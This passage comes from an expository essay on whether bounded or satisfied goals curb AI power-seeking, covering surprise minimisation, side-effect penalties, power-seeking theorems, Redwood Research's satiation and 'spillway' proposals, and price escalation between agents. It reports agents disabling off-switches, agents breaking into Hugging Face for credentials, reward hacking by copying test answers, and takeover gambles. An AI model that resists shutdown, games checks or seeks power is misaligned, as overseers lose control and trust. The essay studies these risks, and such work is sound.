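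These results are impressive for an agent with no task, but they depend on low surprise coinciding with good play. In Tetris, an agent that keeps the board nearly empty sees familiar boards and also avoids losing. Berseth and colleagues chose environments with this property and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent acts. They also note that the choice of what the agent observes strongly affects its behaviour. For example, a depot agent that saw only the stock display would have no reason to shut the door.

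### Active inference and the dark room

A designer can also influence which states the agent expects, and therefore seeks, by giving its model a starting point. When Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's initial record with pictures of a chosen Tetris pattern, such as a checkerboard, the agent tried to reproduce the pattern.

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, makes such expectations the basis of all goals. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a reward is a sensory state that the agent aims to visit often. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, give the standard quantity that the agent tries to keep low, its expected free energy:

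$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(o \mid C)] - \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)] - \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}[q(\theta \mid o,s,\pi)\,\|\,q(\theta)]$$

Here $p(o \mid C)$ is the preferred distribution, which gives high probability to the observations $o$ that the agent should have. The first term is large when a policy $\pi$ leads to observations that are unlikely under that distribution. The other two terms favour policies from which the agent expects to learn more about the current state of the world $s$ and the rules $\theta$ that govern it. For example, if opening a crate would reveal which of four equally likely parts it holds, the agent expects to gain 2 bits of information.

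Suppose the depot's preferred distribution is a bell curve centred on 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. The first term is then the squared distance from 100, divided by 200, plus a constant. This is a homeostatic penalty. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise describes such preferences as models of set points that can work like explicit rewards.

Active inference differs more from reward maximisation when the agent can see the full state of the world. The first two terms then add up to the KL divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers. The agent therefore scores best by matching the preferred spread of outcomes, and always producing the most preferred outcome makes its score worse. If the owners prefer 100 units on 70 per cent of days and 90 units on the rest, an agent that always delivers 100 has a divergence of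 0.36 nats, while one that delivers 100 on 70 per cent of days and 90 on the rest has a divergence of zero.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is correct, because the reward comes from outside. That is true, but the formula above does not solve the problem. It assigns value to learning about the world and its rules but keeps the preferences $C$ fixed, so an agent can still satisfy them by faking the display.

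The best-known objection to minimising surprise is the dark-room problem. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) explains that an agent with this goal would stay in a dark room, where every observation is predictable, even if exploring would be better for its survival.

Friston and colleagues reply, in Furutanpey and Dustdar's account, that an organism's nature gives it prior expectations. An animal expects to be fed and warm, so starving in the dark is very surprising to it. A similar reply applies to the depot agent with the bell curve. An empty, silent depot displays zero, which is 50 nats more surprising to the agent than a display of 100, however predictable the zeros become.

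This answers the objection for agents that have suitable preferences, but the designer must still choose those preferences, just as they would choose a set point. It does not help an agent like SMiRL, whose model comes only from its own recent experience. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, put such an agent in a still maze, and it learned to stand in one place. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, an agent with the same objective learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves.

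Their remedy was an agent that either minimised or maximised surprise, choosing whichever changed surprise more relative to random behaviour. It found the exit of the maze and, in a large field, caught more than half the butterflies. In a small field, where random movement already catches most of them, it learned to avoid butterflies instead. The objective rewards any effect on disorder, in whichever direction is easier, so somebody else has to judge whether the effect is useful.

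Furutanpey and Dustdar's newer proposal rewards an agent for learning how the world works and penalises transitions that stay random after the agent has learned all it can about them. The design should make an agent explore the maze and then settle down. Once the agent knew the depot well, though, only the penalty on randomness would remain, and the agent could reduce that penalty by avoiding unpredictable customers or by making them predictable. The experiments use two ten-by-ten grids, so they cannot show which of these an agent would do in a more complex setting.

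### From hiding to freezing

An agent can hide from disturbances by looking away only if its reward depends on what it sees. If the reward depends on its beliefs about the whole world, looking away does not help, because the agent becomes less certain about whatever it has stopped watching.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built agents of this kind. They give the example of an agent outdoors with a wandering goat. If the agent is rewarded only for being certain where the goat is, it can find the goat and watch it. If it is rewarded for holding the same confident belief over time, it does better to build a fence around the goat. Their main reward is of the second type, and falls as the agent's current belief moves away from its average belief so far.

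One test had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could permanently stop a particle by tagging it. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded only for information found the particles and watched them, while the agent with the belief-based reward found and stopped them. In a Doom game, the belief-based agent turned round and shot approaching monsters, and in a third environment it froze a bouncing box. It achieved nearly as much control as agents with privileged information about the game.

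These experiments confirm that stability can reward control. They also show that the obvious fix for the dark room problem, making the agent care about things it can't see, strengthens this incentive because it gives the agent a reason to go and stop them. But the environments made control easy by including actions such as "tag" and "shoot", and Rhinehart and colleagues were trying to produce control and counted it as success. The monsters also attack, so shooting them is weak evidence of what an agent would do to harmless people.

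The results are worrying because the reward does not distinguish a monster from a customer. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. An agent without safeguards might also trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

### People as a source of surprise

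An agent can make people predictable without force by limiting their choices. Suppose an agent runs a parts depot where each customer is equally likely to ask for any of eight parts, so each visit brings 3 bits of uncertainty. The agent could reduce this uncertainty by learning who tends to order what, or by stocking one part and refusing all other requests.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can achieve perfect prediction either by identifying the hidden facts that determine an outcome or by overwriting the outcome so that its own action determines it. Identifying the facts takes at least as much memory as there is relevant uncertainty, while overwriting takes only enough control over the outcome. Overwriting may therefore be easier when people are complicated and the agent controls the form they fill in. In one of Csaky's examples, a language agent makes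 a later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without finding out what the user wanted.

Csaky also constructs environments in which an agent that minimises its final prediction error always chooses to overwrite, however many hidden facts this leaves unlearned. These constructions show that the failure is possible, but they don't establish how common it is. They also suggest that it would be useful to test whether a surprise-minimising agent could still predict people if it lost its influence over them.

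Recommendation systems raise a similar concern even when they are not explicitly rewarded for stability. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a system trained for long-term results has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating these shifts before release and penalising those that fall outside a trusted region, such as the shifts that would have happened without the system. This penalty on change depends heavily on the baseline the designer chooses.

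### Penalising change

The simplest penalty compares the current state of the environment with its state when the agent started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed why this is a bad idea. In their sushi restaurant example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible and would incur the penalty, so the agent takes it off the belt on the way to its goal, even though leaving it there would take no longer. An agent with no penalty leaves the dish alone.

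If the penalty compares the present with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to interfere with the customer, but it can have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is still penalised for the intact vase after collecting its reward. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt to break.

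Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action only with doing nothing at that step, which avoids both problems. The agent has no reason to undo a rescue once it has paid for it. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures change by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty is

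$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent divides this penalty by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ to put it on a standard scale, then maximises its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times the result. Random goals can be useful because many kinds of damage interfere with many goals at once. Broken machinery, for example, makes almost any task in a factory harder.

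In the depot, suppose the auxiliary goals are to keep the yard clear, earn money and help suppliers. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Clear yard | Money | Suppliers | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: ordinary order | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 0.07 |
| C: careful order | 9 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 0.10 |
| D: theft and tampering | 2 | 31 | 0 | 39 | 1.30 |

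With the uncapped sensor payoff, the penalty never leads the agent to pick the careful order. The agent picks the theft whenever $\lambda$ is below about 7,700 and does nothing at any higher value. If a cap limits the payoff to 100, the agent picks the careful order for any $\lambda$ between zero and 1,000. The cap removes the huge gain from theft, and the penalty breaks the tie this leaves between theft and the careful order. The penalty would not stop the agent from making the sensor display 100 while changing almost nothing else, because that would incur a smaller penalty than the careful order.

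The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it applies to the theft because of the money the agent would gain. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal, so escaping counts as a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to the escape.

Five small grid worlds tested whether an agent using the method would trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, undo a rescue or interfere with a moving pallet. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and a version that compared the world with its starting state stopped the pallet, which it should have left alone.

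A model-free version also disabled the off-switch, because shutdown came two steps later. Comparing one action with one step of inaction gave a penalty of 1, although the full difference was 250. A short comparison could likewise understate the harm from any action that causes damage slowly.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living patterns grow and die. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. They used one auxiliary goal, which a network produced from random exploration, and compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

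| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that AUP reduced side effects so much with one arbitrary goal. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state led to even fewer side effects in two of the still worlds, but in the world with random growth the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP was also sensitive to the strength of its penalty, $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ was large enough the agent stopped moving altogether.

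In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply this idea to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and strengthen the penalty after each observed failure. This kept failure rates close to the chosen targets in coding tasks and text games.

These penalties give an agent a reason not to freeze its surroundings, provided that doing nothing is a sensible comparison, and they do not require it to keep people as they are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. It considers having no incentive to change them often preferable, since preferences also change naturally. A penalty relative to the starting state would give the agent an incentive to preserve preferences, so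 it would resist a customer's change of mind just as the restaurant agent resisted the meal.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when people already depend on the agent. If the depot agent controls the heating, the pipes may burst if it does nothing, and the penalty would then count ordinary maintenance as a disturbance.

### Staying inside a safe region

Engineers often handle stability as a constraint. They mark out a safe set of states and let the agent pursue its task by any route that stays inside. A Lyapunov function helps to enforce this. It gives each state a number $L(s)$ that is lowest at the desired state, and the constraint is that the number must not rise:

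$$L(s_{t+1}) \le L(s_t)$$

If the depot's function $L$ is the squared distance from 100 units and the depot starts with 110, then $L$ starts at 100. An agent that always obeys the rule keeps the stock between 90 and 110, so it can never choose the theft, whatever the reward. The rule is rather strict, because an agent that has reduced the stock from 110 to 105 may not bring it back to 110. A related tool, the barrier function, restricts the agent near the edge of the safe set and leaves it freer inside.

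*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes several ways to combine these functions with a learner. Some methods add the constraint to training, and others replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Researchers have tried them on pendulums, grid worlds and simulated robots. One difficulty highlighted in the review is that a learner without a model of its surroundings has to estimate how its actions will change the function.

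The guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Suppose the depot agent has 110 units and its model predicts that an action will leave 108, which would lower $L$ from 100 to 64. Within the safe set, $L$ changes by at most 20 for each unit of stock, so the predicted fall of 36 ensures that $L$ will not rise if the prediction is wrong by up to 1.8 units. If it is wrong by 3 units, the stock may rise to 111 and leave the safe set, even though the agent calculates that it is obeying the rule.

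*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive a threshold for model error in a learned traffic controller. The proof guarantees that the Lyapunov function will fall if the error is below this threshold, but offers no guarantee above it. A designer can estimate the error from past data, but it may be much larger in an unfamiliar situation.

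Learning the function from data adds another source of doubt. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) used a neural network to learn a Lyapunov function for two joints of a robot, and showed from 499 new samples that the rate of violations was at most 7.39 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, and the robot avoided the unsafe area in the demonstrations. But if violations occurred independently at the maximum rate, there would be a 90 per cent chance of at least one in 30 steps.

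A safe region weakens the motive to control people, because an agent well inside it gains nothing by reducing variation further. Near the edge, the motive can return more strongly. Suppose the depot must always hold at least 80 units, customers may take up to 30 a day, and deliveries take two days. Even with 110 units in stock, the agent can guarantee the minimum only by limiting what customers take. A penalty would let it weigh a brief shortage against turning people away, but a strict constraint requires it to ration. The owners can avoid this by accepting a small chance of a shortage, or by adding the customers' freedom to order as a second constraint, though there may then be no policy that satisfies both.

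## Whether bounded goals remove the incentive to gain power

Control over customers can help a depot agent keep its stock steady, and would help with many other aims too. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open. These are all forms of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

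Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that must prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to raise its chance of success. The goal is bounded, since the machine needs only one proof and its probability of success cannot exceed 1. Capping the payoff therefore does not limit the resources an agent could use. It may still reduce the agent's incentive to acquire them, depending on what the agent already has and what it would risk.

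### Pac-Man and the ghost

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts with a simplified version of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if it goes left, but if it goes right, it can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Two of the three outcomes therefore require survival.

An agent can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 5 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

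| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The maximiser survives in four cases out of six. For the satisficer, survival is more likely than death in two cases and equally likely in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli use a threshold of 3, which gives the same figures. Their caption gives the share of strict preferences as two-thirds, which is correct for the maximiser but not for the satisficer.

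Averaged over the six cases, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. Each outcome takes each utility equally often, so any rule that depends only on utilities and always selects an outcome will select each one a third of the time. Even an agent that seeks the lowest utility survives in four of the six cases. Satisficing makes individual choices less extreme, but it cannot change this average, which results from having two fruits and one ghost.

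### The retargetability theorem

The general result covers any rule that turns a setting $\theta$, such as a utility function, into probabilities for the agent's choices. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes, here death, and $B$ a larger one, here the two fruits. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every setting that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ has $n$ permutations that make $B$ more likely than $A$, and all the permuted settings are different. For the Pac-Man maximiser, $n$ is 2 because a designer can swap the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple.

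Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the permutations of any one setting,

$$\#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) < p(A \mid \theta)\}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of settings. The proof is a counting argument. Every setting that favours $A$ leads to $n$ settings that favour $B$, and none of these overlap, so there must be at least $n$ times as many.

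For the maximiser, the inequality is $4 \ge 2 \times 2$. For the satisficer, it is $2 \ge 2 \times 0$, because ties count on neither side. The satisficer's inequality would hold even if all six cases were ties, so it is a much weaker statement about satisficers than it first appears.

The theorem covers satisficing, quantilizing and picking the best of several random draws whenever $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. This means roughly that relabelling the outcomes can turn $A$ into $n$ different parts of $B$. The tendency to prefer the choice with more options is stronger when the difference in options is larger. If going right opens up 500 times as many options as going left, the reward functions that make a maximiser prefer right outnumber those that make it prefer left by at least 500 to 1.

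The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. If most options involve gaining power, such a quantilizer starts out likely to gain it. But if the base distribution is human behaviour, the quantilizer can make a rare grab for power at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the humans.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, using Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for learning agents. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. The first room has a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a training method never gets out of the first room while exploring, no change in the reward will produce an agent that leaves. Once the method can explore three more rooms, swapping the values of the key and the sword is enough to make the agent leave. They speculate that better training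 methods will be more retargetable, since a method is useful largely because people can use it for many tasks. A satisficer that people can set to any task would be retargetable for the same reason.

### What "most goals" leaves open

The theorem's finding that most permutations favour survival does not imply that a trained agent will probably seek power, because the theorem counts permutations without weighting them by how likely training is to produce each one. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that anyone will build power-seeking agents. Their result is no cause for concern if the agent shares human interests, and it applies only if the agent's choices are retargetable.

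The count also depends on what the goals are about, and the theorem is about power only when the agent cares about outcomes. Suppose four of a player's five possible moves kill it. If its utilities are assigned to the moves themselves, most permutations favour a fatal move, but if they are assigned to where the player ends up, most permutations favour staying alive.

"Most goals prefer" does not always behave like an ordinary preference, because it can run in a circle. In the discussion of Turner's post about the paper *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a reader showed that most parameter settings can favour a first option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first, as can happen when three voters rank three candidates. The reader expected the paper's main cases to avoid this problem.

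Turner has become more cautious about what such arguments imply. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner finds no good evidence that future language models will threaten human existence without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. One of Turner's main worries is instead that people will build agents and give them such tasks.

The biggest gap in the proof for bounded goals is that Pac-Man loses nothing by going right. If a certain cherry lay on the left, and Pac-Man had to risk meeting another ghost to reach a choice of fruits on the right, the proof for satisficers and quantilizers would not apply, because relabelling outcomes cannot make a certain outcome risky. Attempts to gain power in the real world usually carry some risk, and a ceiling on the payoff matters most in those cases.

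### The price of a gamble for power

Suppose an agent's prospects are worth $v$ if it does as it is told, $w$ if it tries to gain power and succeeds, and $\ell$ if it tries and fails. Trying has a higher expected payoff only if the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{v - \ell}{w - \ell}$$

| Agent's situation | Value now | After success | After failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
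| Uncapped payoff | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | more than 1% |
| Bounded, nearly satisfied | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | more than 95% |
| Bounded, half satisfied | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | more than 50% |
| Bounded, nearly satisfied, failure costs little | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | more than 50% |
| Bounded, expects nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | any chance |

The argument from satiation is that an agent already sure of 95 per cent of its maximum payoff has little to gain from power and a lot to lose, so it should refuse even a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success. An agent with an uncapped payoff should accept a gamble that fails 98 times in a hundred if the prize is large enough.

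The last three rows show how much the effect of a cap depends on the agent's circumstances. A cap does little to reduce the incentive to gain power when the agent is far below it, and nothing when the agent has no hope of reaching it honestly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a bounded payoff, but many faced impossible tasks and some expected disqualification, which puts them near the bottom of the table. Their behaviour is evidence against relying on a cap alone, but not against satiation, because they were not satiated.

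A nearly satisfied agent may also gain power in small, low-risk steps. If getting an extra password would raise its chance of meeting its goal from 0.95 to 0.96, and being caught would lower it to 0.94, trying is worthwhile if the chance of not being caught is better than even. If nobody would object, any chance of getting the password is enough. A capped maximiser keeps checking its work for the same reason, since each check can slightly raise its chance of success.

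A threshold satisficer with a bounded payoff and a threshold of 0.95 accepts its present situation, but it also accepts any gamble that succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. Its rule gives it no reason to prefer either, so satiation discourages such gambles only when the limit is part of the agent's payoff.

### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He imagines a "random agent", which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. The process that generates the function must treat all outcomes alike and be able to produce any utility function, but it almost never produces an agent that values everything equally. Because the set of outcomes is finite, every utility function is bounded, so the results also apply to capped maximisers.

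On this account, an agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Even the worst outcome keeps some probability in the weaker position, so the agent can always use the stronger position's extra power to shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

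That certainty is only about which outcome the agent prefers, not how strongly. An agent with 0.95 may be certain to prefer 0.951 but still refuse to take any serious risk to get it.

Few real choices are so clear, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. In an example with ten possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

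| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent with a modest goal prioritises protection against a few bad outcomes over reaching a rare good one. This is reassuring if the bad outcomes are events such as floods and strikes, but less so if they include shutdown by its owners, which the agent would then have a reason to resist.

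Tarsney argues that power-seeking is easiest to predict in an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are already very good without such power and agents that would lose a lot by seeking it. An agent with a bounded goal can be in the first group if that goal is close to fulfilled, and an agent with strong rivals or watchful owners can be in the second.

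Extra options quickly lose value under a simple distribution that Tarsney mentions for future calculations, in which each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ outcomes is then worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, so going from one available outcome to 19 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95, but going from 19 to 99 raises it only to 0.99. An agent that valued its options at these averages, and would have nothing left if it failed, would need a 96 per cent chance of success to risk 19 options for 99.

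Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends will accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### From usefulness to pursuit

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments about AI catastrophe move too quickly from what would be useful to what agents will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people get what they want, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care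 about other people and the law.

Thorstad's detailed criticism is of a theorem about optimal policies that Turner and others published in 2021, but the 2022 theorem counts permutations in much the same way. Thorstad calls these permutations motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that does not mean this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making crime more likely.

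The theorems suggest that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. Another objection is that a designer could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in different ways. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or it fails because a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

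This is a strong case against treating the share of permutations as a probability. It does not show that training produces safe goals, and Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crudely misreading their instructions. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good reasons. But a month after the paper's date, the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly exceeded their assignment, some of them to obtain credentials or computing infrastructure. That supports the claim that agents sometimes pursue power as a means, although obtaining credentials to pass a test falls far short of disempowering humanity.

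Thorstad's analysis also suggests that bounded goals could help prevent rapid swamping, Thorstad's term for a dangerous misalignment in which an agent values some goal so highly that achieving enough of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. If an agent counts that harm as −100 and each unit in the depot as one point, 101 units outweigh the harm. Capping the depot's value at 10 points prevents this, however much stock it holds. The cap helps only because the agent counts the harm. An agent that gives the harm no weight would disempower people to gain the last hundredth of a point below the cap, if it were sure enough of success.

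### Giving AI systems what they want

If satisfied agents have less to gain from power, developers could try to keep their agents satisfied. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Its main example is a model that has come to want high scores from whatever grades its work, which a developer can grant with almost no resources. The post compares such a preference to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to get food.

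The developer first has to find out how large a benefit is enough for the model. For each kind of task, it offers the model a choice between a guaranteed benefit and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever the model wants most among the things the developer can easily provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. It adjusts the guaranteed benefit until the model is roughly indifferent between the two. It then provides that benefit on every task unless it catches the model undermining the developer's control, and it can add a small bonus for good work.

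In theory, a model whose preferences are all easy to satisfy would then try to take over only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developer will keep satisfying them. At 90 per cent confidence, it would need a chance of about 89 per cent, and at 50 per cent confidence, about 50 per cent. A developer that lies to its models during tests therefore weakens this protection by lowering their confidence in it.

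Redwood Research concedes several limits. The method cannot work indefinitely, because a vastly more capable system may be almost certain that a takeover would succeed. A less capable system may attempt one because it overestimates its chances. Payment may also make a model lazy, and training it to work hard again may teach it to want more.

A more serious problem is that a model may have ambitious goals alongside its easily satisfied ones. In the post's example, a model is driven 90 per cent by easily satisfied preferences and 10 per cent by ambitious, misaligned ones. Once the developer has satisfied the easy preferences, only the ambitious goals direct the model's behaviour, although it could still lose what the developer gives it if it is caught. The developer therefore needs good evidence about the model's other goals. A model's desire for a high score may be misleading evidence, because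 OpenAI notes that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. A guaranteed score would satisfy the first kind of model, but it would not satisfy the hidden objective of the second.

Finding out what a model wants is also hard. The post describes two informal trials in which Claude 4.6 Opus could choose between a charity donation and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly took the donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations are too few to establish whether that is true, and a model might deny such preferences because it expects developers to disapprove.

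Developers could train a model to have a preference that is easy to satisfy, instead of searching for one it already has. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes teaching a model to want a good score on its current task and nothing beyond it. If flawed training rewards cheating, it is then meant to strengthen this harmless desire instead of a desire for long-term power. Once the model is deployed, the developer tells it that its score will be perfect whatever it does. The model should then have less to gain from a takeover and no reason to cheat. This fails if the desire for a score has displaced the model's better motives, because little would be left to guide it. It also fails if cheating has become a reflex that no longer serves any goal.

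*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes an early test. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, on programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could see the checks and pass by copying the expected answers into its code. During training, its instructions described its desire for a score as unsatisfied. When the researchers told it that the desire was satisfied, on ten problems held back for testing, it cheated less, even though training had rewarded cheating.

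The effect depended on how the researchers had fine-tuned the model before the main training. They had used documents about a character with this motivation and examples of how that character reasons. Without the examples, the model cheated as much in testing as in training.

Readers of the post doubted that satisfaction explained the result, because the model might have learned to cheat under one set of instructions and failed to do so under another. To make this easier to check, they suggested using test instructions that differed from the training ones by only a few words. The experiment also measured cheating on small programming problems, where the model had no power to gain and nothing to lose by trying.

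## Several agents: escalation, shared resources and adjustable aspirations

A bounded goal does little to limit an agent if the bound depends on what another agent does. An agent stocking a depot stops at 100 units if that is its target, but if its target is 10% more than a rival agent holds, it can stop only if the rival does.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

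Eisen, quoted in Adweek, found a pattern in the prices set by the two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round multiplied both prices by $0.9983 \times 1.270589$, or about 1.27, so they doubled roughly every three days.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). After that, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From there, the price would take about 51 days to return to its peak under the same two rules.

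Both rules are reasonable. A seller who wants to be cheapest can undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed, Digital Trends reported, that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath. Each rule holds a price at a fixed ratio to the competitor's price, much as a homeostatic agent holds a quantity at its set point. Neither rule searches for the most profitable price. Against a competitor whose price stayed at $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06.

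Coupled rules can therefore cause runaway escalation even if neither agent maximises anything. A ceiling in either seller's rule would have stopped the rise. If bordeebook had never charged more than $200, profnath's price would have settled at $199.66.

### When each agent's best response raises the other's

An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other agent is doing. Suppose each of two depots needs 50 units for its own customers, plus a reserve in case its rival buys up the market. It sets the reserve at $k$ times the rival's stock, and loses points for any distance from the resulting target. If the rival holds $y$ units, the best response is

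$$x = 50 + ky$$

When $k$ is below 1, the two depots settle at $50/(1-k)$ units each. That is 100 units if $k$ is 0.5, and 500 if $k$ is 0.9. Escalation can therefore be wasteful even when it stops, since 500 units is ten times what each depot's customers need. When $k$ is 1 or more, the depots never settle. Starting with 50 units each and a $k$ of 1.1, both hold more than 9,000 units after 30 rounds.

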